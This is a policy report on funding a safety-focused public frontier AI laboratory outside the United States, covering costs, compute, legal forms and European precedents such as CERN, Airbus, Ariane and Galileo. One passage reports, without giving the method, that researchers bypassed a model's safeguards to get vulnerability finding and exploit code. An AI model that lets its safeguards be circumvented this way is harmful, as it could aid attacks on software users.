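# Could pooled public funding sustain a safety-focused frontier AI developer outside the United States?

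## What is being proposed, and why outside the United States?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models whose capabilities are at or near the best in the world. Nearly all are American or Chinese companies. Researchers and governments, mostly in Europe, have proposed creating another with pooled public funding, meaning money, computing time or guarantees that several governments commit to a shared project. Many also want it to work under safety conditions, which are binding rules on what a developer must test, secure, disclose or withhold before it trains, uses or releases a model. On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the European Commission launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

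A developer starts training with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a vast body of text, code and images. The network predicts missing pieces of this material, and the developer adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In a second stage, the developer uses expert examples, human feedback and tasks with checkable answers to train the model to follow instructions and complete work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Public programmes ration computing power in GPU hours, each equal to one AI chip running for one hour. The developer either keeps the finished model's parameters secret and sells access over the internet, or publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone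 can download and run.

A frontier developer needs chips, people and data, and each is distributed differently around the world. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. By its count, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the rest of the G7 together has 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about people, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to a project outside the United States, because it counts a French researcher who settled in California decades ago. Most of the data a developer needs is already public.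 The expensive part is expert labelling, and partners could share that cost.

The economic case for pooling is that countries can split the cost of training a model, which is the part a mid-sized economy cannot afford alone. Training costs the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. If training costs F and serving a country's users costs S, that country pays F + S alone and F/n + S when n countries split the training bill equally.

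### Legal forms for a shared project

Governments that want to split F can use several legal vehicles. The oldest is the treaty organisation, for which CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example. States ratify a convention that creates the body and obliges each of them to pay. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports that CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories, attributes CERN's success to its funding and governance. Only public money funds it, and neither industry nor any single country nor the Commission controls it directly. Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. Because the treaty secures the funding, projects can run for decades. Ratification takes time, though CERN's convention, signed in July 1953, took effect about fifteen months later.

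A joint undertaking is an EU legal body through which the Commission, member states and sometimes companies fund a shared programme. EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, buys and shares supercomputers in this way. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends the same form for a laboratory that would build trustworthy models. The laboratory would be set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, and member countries would remain in control.

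Smaller groups of countries can use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which needs at least three member states and a Commission decision. One such consortium, the Alliance for Language Technologies, pools data and models for European languages.

The last option is a jointly owned company, as Airbus became. It sells products, and its owners can later sell their shares. Leicht (2026) proposes this for AI in *The Moonshot*. Treasuries would carry the early risk and own the resulting laboratory, and a government that left early would forfeit its contribution. In all four forms, governments may press for geographic return, the rule or practice of giving a country's firms contracts in proportion to what the country paid in.

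### One label, several projects

"CERN for AI" suggests a treaty body doing open science, while "Airbus for AI" suggests a business with state shareholders. In practice, people use the CERN label for almost any international AI proposal. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the label's first public use to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus at a Geneva summit in 2017, and describes the idea as still ambiguous.

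The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", and found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure European computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. This summary comes second-hand from the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, in a reply that its author says Claude helped write. Other uses of the label support the summary, and the most useful way to group them is by what the institution would produce.

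Some proposals, including the Oxford Martin memo and the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, would produce AI models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes a more ambitious scheme of this kind, in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would build highly secure chips and data centres together and agree on a plan for scaling AI safely beyond human levels. His coalition would try to bring in the American companies, whereas a European laboratory would compete with them.

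Others would produce research. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a CERN-like body for work on AI risks. It would have its own computers and offer places to researchers from countries that lack such resources. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models. Such a project could succeed without training its own frontier model. The CERN label has since spread to the use of AI in other sciences, as in Koukoulopoulos's *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026). The EU already has a modest virtual institute of that sort, RAISE, with €107 million in EU funding according to Digital Watch (*EU invests €107 million in RAISE for AI in science*).

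A testing body would examine other developers' models. The LessWrong post favours a similar body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and supports inspections. The new body would follow a treaty that sets red lines for AI development.

The remaining group of proposals involves shared computing. Swissinfo applies the CERN label to the EU's AI gigafactories, large and mostly privately financed data centres from which EuroHPC and member states will buy computing time. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records the same label for ICAIN, a decentralised network launched by Switzerland that shares computing power, data and talent for projects in climate, health, agriculture and humanitarian aid. A government can pay for a great deal of this and still have no frontier developer, because that also requires a team training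 a model.

Only the first family of proposals is for a safety-focused frontier developer. The others are relevant as suppliers to that developer, as its inspectors, or as cheaper uses of the same money.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues give a reason for a government to own such a developer rather than buy the product. They argue that a country that cannot train frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese models, the supplier's government could copy sensitive data, withhold the best capabilities, worsen the terms of trade or cut off the service, and the models would reflect the supplier's values. If it limits its use of foreign systems, it would fall behind as others apply frontier AI to their economies, laboratories and armed forces.

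The memo compares four ways of getting frontier AI. Importing closed models is cheap at first, but access can be revoked. Open-weight models reduce this dependency but trail the best closed models, by more than six months according to one passage and by about three months on certain capabilities according to another. The memo also predicts that security agencies will oppose the release of open-weight models once these become dangerous enough. National champions, each a single company backed by one state, duplicate one another's infrastructure and stay behind. Only the multinational partnership is rated well on capability, sovereignty and cost. These ratings are the memo's own, and it was written to advocate the partnership. The capability rating is also for a project that nobody had built.

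The danger of a cut-off was easier to judge after June 2026.

### The Fable 5 export controls

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

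A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company under restriction, contends that this was minor because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, could attribute the order only to reported ways of bypassing the safeguards.

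The US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and the outage about 19. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds it up to three.

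In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its research. The foreign partners in the cybersecurity programme were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the order a reversal of American policy, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A foreign ministry that had hedged by buying from both companies would therefore have had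 little protection.

Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the mood among American allies as fear, disorientation and alienation. Leicht thinks the order was not about them. In this account, officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and used the strongest tool available at short notice, and the allies were "mere collateral damage". Some allies protested or tried to negotiate because they assumed the order concerned them. This is a commentator's interpretation and does not establish what any government concluded. European plans also predated the order. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had already called for a CERN for AI, and the Oxford Martin memo had appeared seven months before the order.

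### Is buying access enough?

Leicht's first preference is for allied countries to keep buying American AI. They should become good at using it, negotiate secure access and make American companies depend on them in turn, so that cutting them off would hurt both sides. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested a collective version of this approach, a public-private partnership modelled on bodies such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, to spread access to frontier systems among countries that lack them.

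Leicht lists the few premises on which the disagreement depends. Buying is enough if a model some months behind the best is nearly as useful, or if Washington proves reliable over the long run. Waiting also makes sense if today's way of building models stops yielding progress and a cheaper one replaces it. If none of these holds, a country needs its own frontier system, and Leicht thinks the evidence increasingly supports that conclusion.

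The June episode supports both sides. It was short, American customers lost the model too, and everyone could still use Anthropic's older models, so the harm to an ordinary foreign business was probably small. But no commercial contract could have prevented it, because the seller had to obey the order. To prevent a repeat, an access deal would have to bind the US government itself, and Leicht doubts that economic interdependence restrains the current administration.

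Owning the model would also leave some of the dependency in place. The leading AI chips are designed in the United States, and export controls can cover chips as easily as models. Abecassis and colleagues partly accept this, and advise the partnership to focus on models first and reduce its use of foreign-owned computing over time.

None of this reasoning concerns safety. A government could want a sovereign laboratory without caring much how cautious it was, and a laboratory racing to catch up has reasons to cut corners. The LessWrong post argues that a catch-up laboratory would be two or three model generations behind and do little for safety, because the field lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply. Supporters reply that a laboratory can sell reliability. Abecassis and colleagues expect hospitals, banks and similar buyers to hold off on AI tools until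 they can control and trust them, and think countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to serve these buyers.

### Three tests

A developer that served both purposes, independence and safety, would have to pass three tests.

The developer's models must stay close to the best in capability. If it matched the frontier once and then fell behind, its members would again face the choice between dependency and weakness. Cost estimates range from the Centre for Future Generations' €30–35 billion over three years to Leicht's rough figure of $500 billion over four.

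The developer's funding must last beyond one budget cycle. The EU sets its long-term budget for seven years at a time and national parliaments vote on theirs annually, but a developer has to keep training new models to stay at the frontier. Even a large initial sum would not be enough if continued funding depended on the enthusiasm of the governments that founded the project.

The laboratory's safety conditions must be binding, meaning that someone outside its management can enforce them even when they cause delays or cost money. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 are substantial, but the company made them to one government during a dispute, and the industry-wide standard it wants to help write would be voluntary. Public owners could write binding conditions into a founding treaty or a funding contract. They would also face pressure to relax those conditions, because a model held back for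 testing falls behind its rivals, and a laboratory that has fallen behind is harder to defend in the next budget.

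## What does it cost to reach the frontier and stay there?

Estimates of the cost of a frontier developer range from about €30 billion to about $500 billion, while some Chinese developers have reportedly trained models for a few million. Much of the difference comes from which costs are included. The lowest figures cover only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. A developer also has to pay for experiments to decide how to do that run, data, staff, bought or rented chips, and the computing power to answer users' requests afterwards.

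Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate the company's total costs in 2025 at about $9.7 billion. About $4.1 billion of that went on computing power for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing power for customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. A developer doing the same research without any customers would have needed roughly $7 billion that year.

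Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of this went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). AI agents that do research themselves used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, while safety work used about 6%, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026).

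### Three estimates

*CERN for AI*, a Centre for Future Generations paper by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, reaches the €30–35 billion estimate by adding up individual costs at 2024 prices. Its plan includes 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips at €65,000 each, which amounts to 400,000 Blackwell-generation chips because each superchip contains two. Networking, buildings and cooling bring the capital cost to €24.5 billion, and 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year add €4.5 billion. The €1.5 billion for energy looks too high, because the paper's stated electricity price and power draw give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly changes the total.

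In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues estimated the cost of a single training run and a single cluster of chips. They started from two models made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using the cost of training Grok 4 (about $480 million) and of the hardware behind Grok 3 (about $3 billion). They then assumed costs would keep growing at their historical rates, 2.4 times a year for a leading run and 1.9 times for a leading cluster. The run figure covers electricity and a share of the hardware's price, but excludes staff. The cluster figure covers servers and networking. Neither figure is an annual budget, because a leading lab may pay for several runs and clusters in a year. Other forecasters expected much higher costs. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.15 billion on the memo's trend.

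Leicht estimates the cost of matching the computing capacity that one large American lab has already scheduled. The estimate includes about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, $25 billion to rent computing power while the data centres are built, and another $25 billion to buy out roughly half of the existing companies in the participating countries, such as Mistral and Cohere. The largest addition to the hardware is $80 billion for electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres and other measures to maintain voters' support. Leicht warns that the hardware numbers "might be off by a lot" and is reasonably confident only of the order of magnitude.

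| | Juijn and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | A laboratory for three years | One run and one cluster, by year | A laboratory for four years |
| Total | €31.5 billion | Run: $0.5 billion (2025) to $6.6 billion (2028). Cluster: $3 billion to $20.6 billion | About $500 billion |
| Blackwell-class chips | 400,000 | Not stated | 3 million |
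| Chips in working data centres | €24.5 billion | Servers and networking only | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | Excluded | $65 billion |
| Buyouts, interim rental, political costs | None | None | $130 billion |

Hardware accounts for most of the gap between the two laboratory budgets. Leicht's project would have 7.5 times as many chips, at $92,000–100,000 per installed chip, against about €61,000 in the European plan. Leicht's higher price allows for a crowded chip market and inexperienced builders. Pay differs even more. Both laboratories would have a core staff of about 3,000, but Leicht's $40 billion for the main technical staff comes to about $3.3 million per person per year. American labs pay partly in shares that could become very valuable, and a public project would have to match that in cash.

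The two laboratories would also do different work. Juijn and colleagues would divide the computing power among three to ten research programmes, each pursuing a different approach to trustworthy AI. They advise the EU against trying to beat American companies at the current way of building models. Leicht would copy the American companies' method, because no other method has reached the frontier.

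The date of each estimate matters as much as its design. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The European budget works out at €10.5 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total costs in 2025. Leicht's works out at $125 billion a year, which Anthropic's compute spending would reach around the middle of 2027 if the trend held. The comparison is loose, since both plans buy chips outright and Anthropic mostly rents them. Still, €31.5 billion was a fair price for a place near the frontier in 2025 but would not be enough now.

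### What the leaders spend

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). At that rate it would spend more on compute in a year than Juijn and colleagues budgeted for everything over three years. About half of the money went on short-term capacity, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts. A new laboratory in a hurry would probably have to pay similarly high prices. Anthropic's contracts for future chips come to $800 billion, more than the cost of Leicht's whole project.

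OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing power in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Frontier labs rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, which are spending several times as much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected over $1 trillion for 2027.

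Counting chips avoids some of the problems of comparing budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If one Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the European plan would have provided about a million H100 equivalents, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Leicht's 3 million chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, about as much capacity as some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have by the end of 2026. A coalition that began now and took four years to build would reach that level only in 2030. Leicht's partial answer is that the project would have few users to serve at first, so it could put nearly all its chips into research.

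The leaders may also slow down. Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The industry could afford that only if growth in the whole economy accelerated dramatically. Slower growth at the top would make catching up cheaper, though the leaders would keep the chips they already had.

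### Turning GPU hours into a model

European programmes grant computing time, so comparing them with the frontier means converting GPU hours into training compute. The conversion is a multiplication:

operations = GPU hours × 3,600 seconds × the chip's operations per second × the fraction of that speed achieved in practice

EFAI's figure of 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running constantly. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half as many, or 10^15, with the more precise 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% of the theoretical speed is a reasonable assumption. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, 100 million GPU hours provide about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough for one large run a year with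 nothing left for experiments.

Each assumption can change the answer. A GPU hour does not specify the type of chip, and newer chips do more computation in an hour. The laboratory must also decide how much of its allowance to use for the final run.

| Chip and number format | Speed achieved | Share of hours for the final run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | All | 1.4 × 10^26 |
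| H100, 16-bit | 30% | All | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | All | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 40% | All | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | A quarter | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 40% | A quarter | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The last row is probably closest to how a working laboratory would operate on current hardware. Even a quarter may be too large a share for the final run, given how much the leading developers spend on research.

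EFAI's allowance of 100 million H100 hours is worth between $170 million and $570 million. The lower value uses a price of about $1.70 an hour, which is OpenAI's $16 billion in 2025 spread over the average number of chips it had that year. The higher value uses a price of at most $5.70 an hour, based on Anthropic's agreement to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and part of a second data centre. At these prices, Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026, which cost at least $5.9 billion, would have come to between 1 and 3.4 billion hours, or 20 to 70 times EFAI's allowance on an annual basis.

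### Could a developer manage with less?

A training run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations is small compared with what Belfield (2024) thought possible by 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a possible run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the size of the one behind OpenAI's GPT-4. That run would need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Belfield noted that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for planning around runs of that size.

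Algorithms have since improved a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some took well under that amount, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore took less than five times as many operations as GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25. If a public laboratory knew everything Anthropic knows, 100 million GPU hours would be more than enough for a training run of that size.

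Kaplan's data give one reason why. After the first stage of training, Anthropic measures how well a model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well on this measure but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index. The improvement came from the second stage of training. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text.

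According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure does include the second stage. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's wording covers only "most" models, which leaves room for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have used more. Nesov reasons that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a newcomer using those methods would still need 10^26 to match it. That is about 70 million H100-hours, most of EFAI's annual figure, for a model that Anthropic released in June 2026.

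The total for a single model also leaves out much of the work behind it. Developers use other models to write synthetic training data and grade answers, and they train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that regulators' compute totals often miss this work. The total for a single model also excludes experiments and failed runs. At the rental prices above, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $120 million and $400 million. Even at the higher price, Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 15 such runs. Cheap final runs depend on a very expensive research programme, and McCandlish himself says computing power remains an important basis for research.

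### How far efficiency carries a follower

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that took 10^26 operations to reach one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next. If neither side's compute grew, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 years). It would still never close the gap, because the leader benefits from the same improvements.

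This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equally good methods. Leading labs keep their methods secret, and some methods bring large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a run 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tests its ideas only on small models could discard the ones that would help most at large scale.

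Finding new methods also takes computing power, though estimates of how much vary with what one counts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which algorithmic progress depends partly on investment in compute, so a lab that buys fewer chips also discovers less. Some individual discoveries, however, took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that FlashAttention, a widely used way of speeding up a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10^20 operations to develop, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26-operation training run. That figure leaves out the compute a laboratory spends on ideas that fail. Even so, it suggests that a public laboratory with good researchers could contribute new methods well before it could afford the largest runs.

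The most encouraging evidence for a cheaper route comes from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Revenue is an imperfect guide to research spending, since investors or a parent company can cover losses.

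A three-month gap is surprisingly small, because at sixfold annual progress it corresponds to only about a 1.6-fold difference in training compute between developers with equally good methods. Kimi's makers may have used nearly as much compute as the leaders, or benchmarks may overstate their model's abilities. They may also have learned from the leaders' models, by distilling them or studying what they can do. Raschka's comparison leaves out the cost of the experiments behind Kimi and the stronger models that American labs have not put on sale.

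Leicht expects learning from others to get harder. Followers can distil and imitate only models they can use, and the American government or the labs may restrict the best ones. The labs are also using their own coding agents to speed up research, so a lab that keeps its best agent to itself can widen its lead. Leicht therefore considers permanent following unstable and wants the coalition to fund the whole project or none of it. There is no sign of this widening yet in the public gap, since Kimi's three-month lag is at the short end of the range that Abecassis and colleagues gave a year earlier.

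## Which European joint projects reached the technological frontier?

European governments have pooled money before to catch up with the United States. CERN's accelerators, Airbus's airliners, the Ariane rockets and the Galileo navigation satellites all reached or came close to the best level in the world. Getting there took from six years to more than thirty.

### CERN

Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953 because none of them could afford an accelerator to match the American ones. An accelerator brings particles close to the speed of light and makes them collide. Higher energies let physicists create heavier particles. CERN's designers first planned a larger version of an existing American machine. In 1952 some of them visited Brookhaven National Laboratory, where physicists explained a way they had just found to focus a beam far more tightly. CERN dropped its plan and designed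 a more powerful machine around the new method. That machine, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in November 1959 and held the world energy record until Brookhaven finished a similar one the next year.

CERN had caught up in six years, helped by a rival that gave away its best idea. The leading AI labs keep theirs secret.

CERN's accelerator was comparable to Brookhaven's, but CERN took longer to produce major discoveries. Physicists at Brookhaven made discoveries in 1962, 1964 and 1974 that later won Nobel Prizes. CERN's first result of similar importance came in 1973, and its first Nobel Prize came in 1984, for finding the W and Z particles. The American teams had more experience and better detectors. A public AI laboratory could likewise start with enough chips but without people who had used that many before.

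CERN took a lasting lead with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The US Congress had cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's member states approved the LHC the following year and put it in a 27-kilometre tunnel the laboratory already owned. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost hundreds of millions of francs more than planned, and the start slipped from 2005 to 2008. The delay did little harm because nobody else was building a machine of that energy. In July 2012 CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought since the 1960s.

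CERN's share of the cost of building the Large Hadron Collider was about 4.3 billion Swiss francs for materials, or 6.5 billion including staff. Member states fund CERN in proportion to their national income, and the United States, Japan and others contributed equipment for the collider. A director-general runs the laboratory, while a council of the member states approves its budget and large projects. CERN's users are physicists who propose experiments and publish their findings, so it has never depended on sales.

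### Airbus

Airbus had to sell aircraft from the start. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief that argues for a jointly owned AI company, describes the problem European governments faced in the late 1960s. Each country's firms were developing their own aircraft, and none sold enough to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Development also cost so much that a failed airliner could bankrupt its maker. Boeing's 747 cost $1–2 billion to develop, or about $10–20 billion in today's money.

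France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the A300 together. Britain's government had just pulled out, though a British company stayed on to make the wings, and Spain joined in 1971. The A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus went more than a year with hardly any new buyers. In 1977 it lent four aircraft to the American carrier Eastern Airlines for a free six-month trial, and Eastern then ordered 23. Governments kept funding Airbus through those years. The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital flight controls instead of mechanical ones, and by then Airbus was ahead of Boeing in at least one important technology. In 2003, 34 years after the original agreement, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

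The main form of support was repayable launch aid. A government lends a manufacturer part of the cost of developing a particular aircraft, and the manufacturer repays it through a levy on each one sold. The government recovers its money, and sometimes earns more, if the aircraft sells well, but it bears much of the loss if the aircraft fails. A commercial bank would charge a high interest rate to take that risk, but governments charged less.

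The United States objected to this difference and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004. The WTO's judges found that European governments had provided about $18 billion in subsidised financing. In 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, but by then Airbus had been a match for Boeing for well over a decade. The WTO had also found illegal subsidies to Boeing, and in 2020 it allowed the EU to impose tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods. The two sides suspended the tariffs in 2021. A public AI company that sold its models abroad could expect a similar complaint, and probably a faster one, since the United States now imposes tariffs without waiting for the WTO.

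Decisions at Airbus were slow for its first thirty years. Until 2001 it was a consortium that marketed the aircraft, while the partner companies owned the factories and did not share their cost figures. France made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft, Germany built most of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Tan and colleagues say this division of labour made production more efficient, but it also caused problems. German and French engineers working on the A380, a giant airliner, used incompatible versions of the same design software, so the wiring did not fit and deliveries slipped by about two years. This happened five years after the partners had merged their operations into one company.

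### Ariane

In the early 1970s France and West Germany built a communications satellite, Symphonie, but had no rocket able to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if the two countries did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat, the American-led satellite operator. This restriction resembled the Fable 5 controls of June 2026, except that its purpose was openly commercial. In response, European governments approved their own rocket, Ariane, in 1973. France paid more than 60% of the cost and accepted most of the risk of overruns, and its space agency, CNES, managed the work.

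The first Ariane flew in December 1979. Three months later, CNES and European companies created Arianespace, the first company to sell launches commercially. Ariane 4, which flew from 1988 to 2003, succeeded in 113 of 116 launches and won about half the world market for commercial satellites. Its engineering stood out more for reliability than for novelty. American policy also helped Ariane. NASA had tried to put nearly all satellites on the Space Shuttle and had let its conventional rockets run down. After the Challenger accident in January 1986, the US government took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and Ariane was the obvious alternative.

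Ariane later lost its lead through a similar misjudgement. In December 2014 ministers approved Ariane 6, a cheaper rocket that could still fly only once. A year later the American company SpaceX landed the first stage of its Falcon 9 after an orbital launch, and in 2017 it flew a used one. European governments kept to their design. Ariane 6 cost about €4 billion to develop and first flew in July 2024, four years late. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets more than 130 times that year.

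Europe's previous rocket had retired in 2023 and the war in Ukraine had ended the use of Russian ones, so European governments paid SpaceX to launch their own Galileo navigation satellites. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) presents the changes of rocket as a distinction, because no other programme has put satellites of the same mass into the same orbit on four different rockets. But relying on SpaceX also showed how far Europe had lost the independence that Ariane was supposed to secure. Ariane 6 now flies regularly, with European governments as dependable customers and an annual subsidy of up to €340 million. Its biggest commercial customer is Amazon, which has its own reasons to avoid relying on SpaceX. The programme has restored Europe's access to space, but it is far behind the frontier on cost and launch rate.

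### Galileo

Galileo, Europe's equivalent of GPS, nearly collapsed because of poor early management. In November 2000 the Commission expected the system to cost €3.33 billion and to start commercial service in 2008. It expected private investors to supply almost half of the money, including at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the full set of satellites, and predicted that the system would need no public subsidies after 2007.

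The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) explains why Galileo never attracted private investors. A private company would have built and run the satellites and recovered its money from users, but GPS already offered its basic signal free of charge. The company would also have been responsible for a European Space Agency (ESA) design that included untested components, such as a new type of atomic clock. No insurance model existed for accidents caused by a faulty signal. The nearest precedent, the British military communications system Skynet, had a reliable paying customer in the Ministry of Defence, but Galileo had no comparable customer.

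Two groups of companies were competing, which might have kept the price down, but in 2005 they proposed a joint bid and the programme's managers accepted it. The Commission had never estimated what the satellites would cost if it simply bought them, so it had nothing to compare the bid with.

From July to December 2005, governments blocked the negotiations and the technical work while they argued over which companies would join the merged group and where the control centres and headquarters would go. A mediator settled the dispute by giving several countries a share. Galileo would have two identical control centres, each with equipment run from both Germany and Italy, although one working centre and one backup would have been enough. The auditors estimated that the standstill and the settlement cost €103 million and delayed the project by four and a half months.

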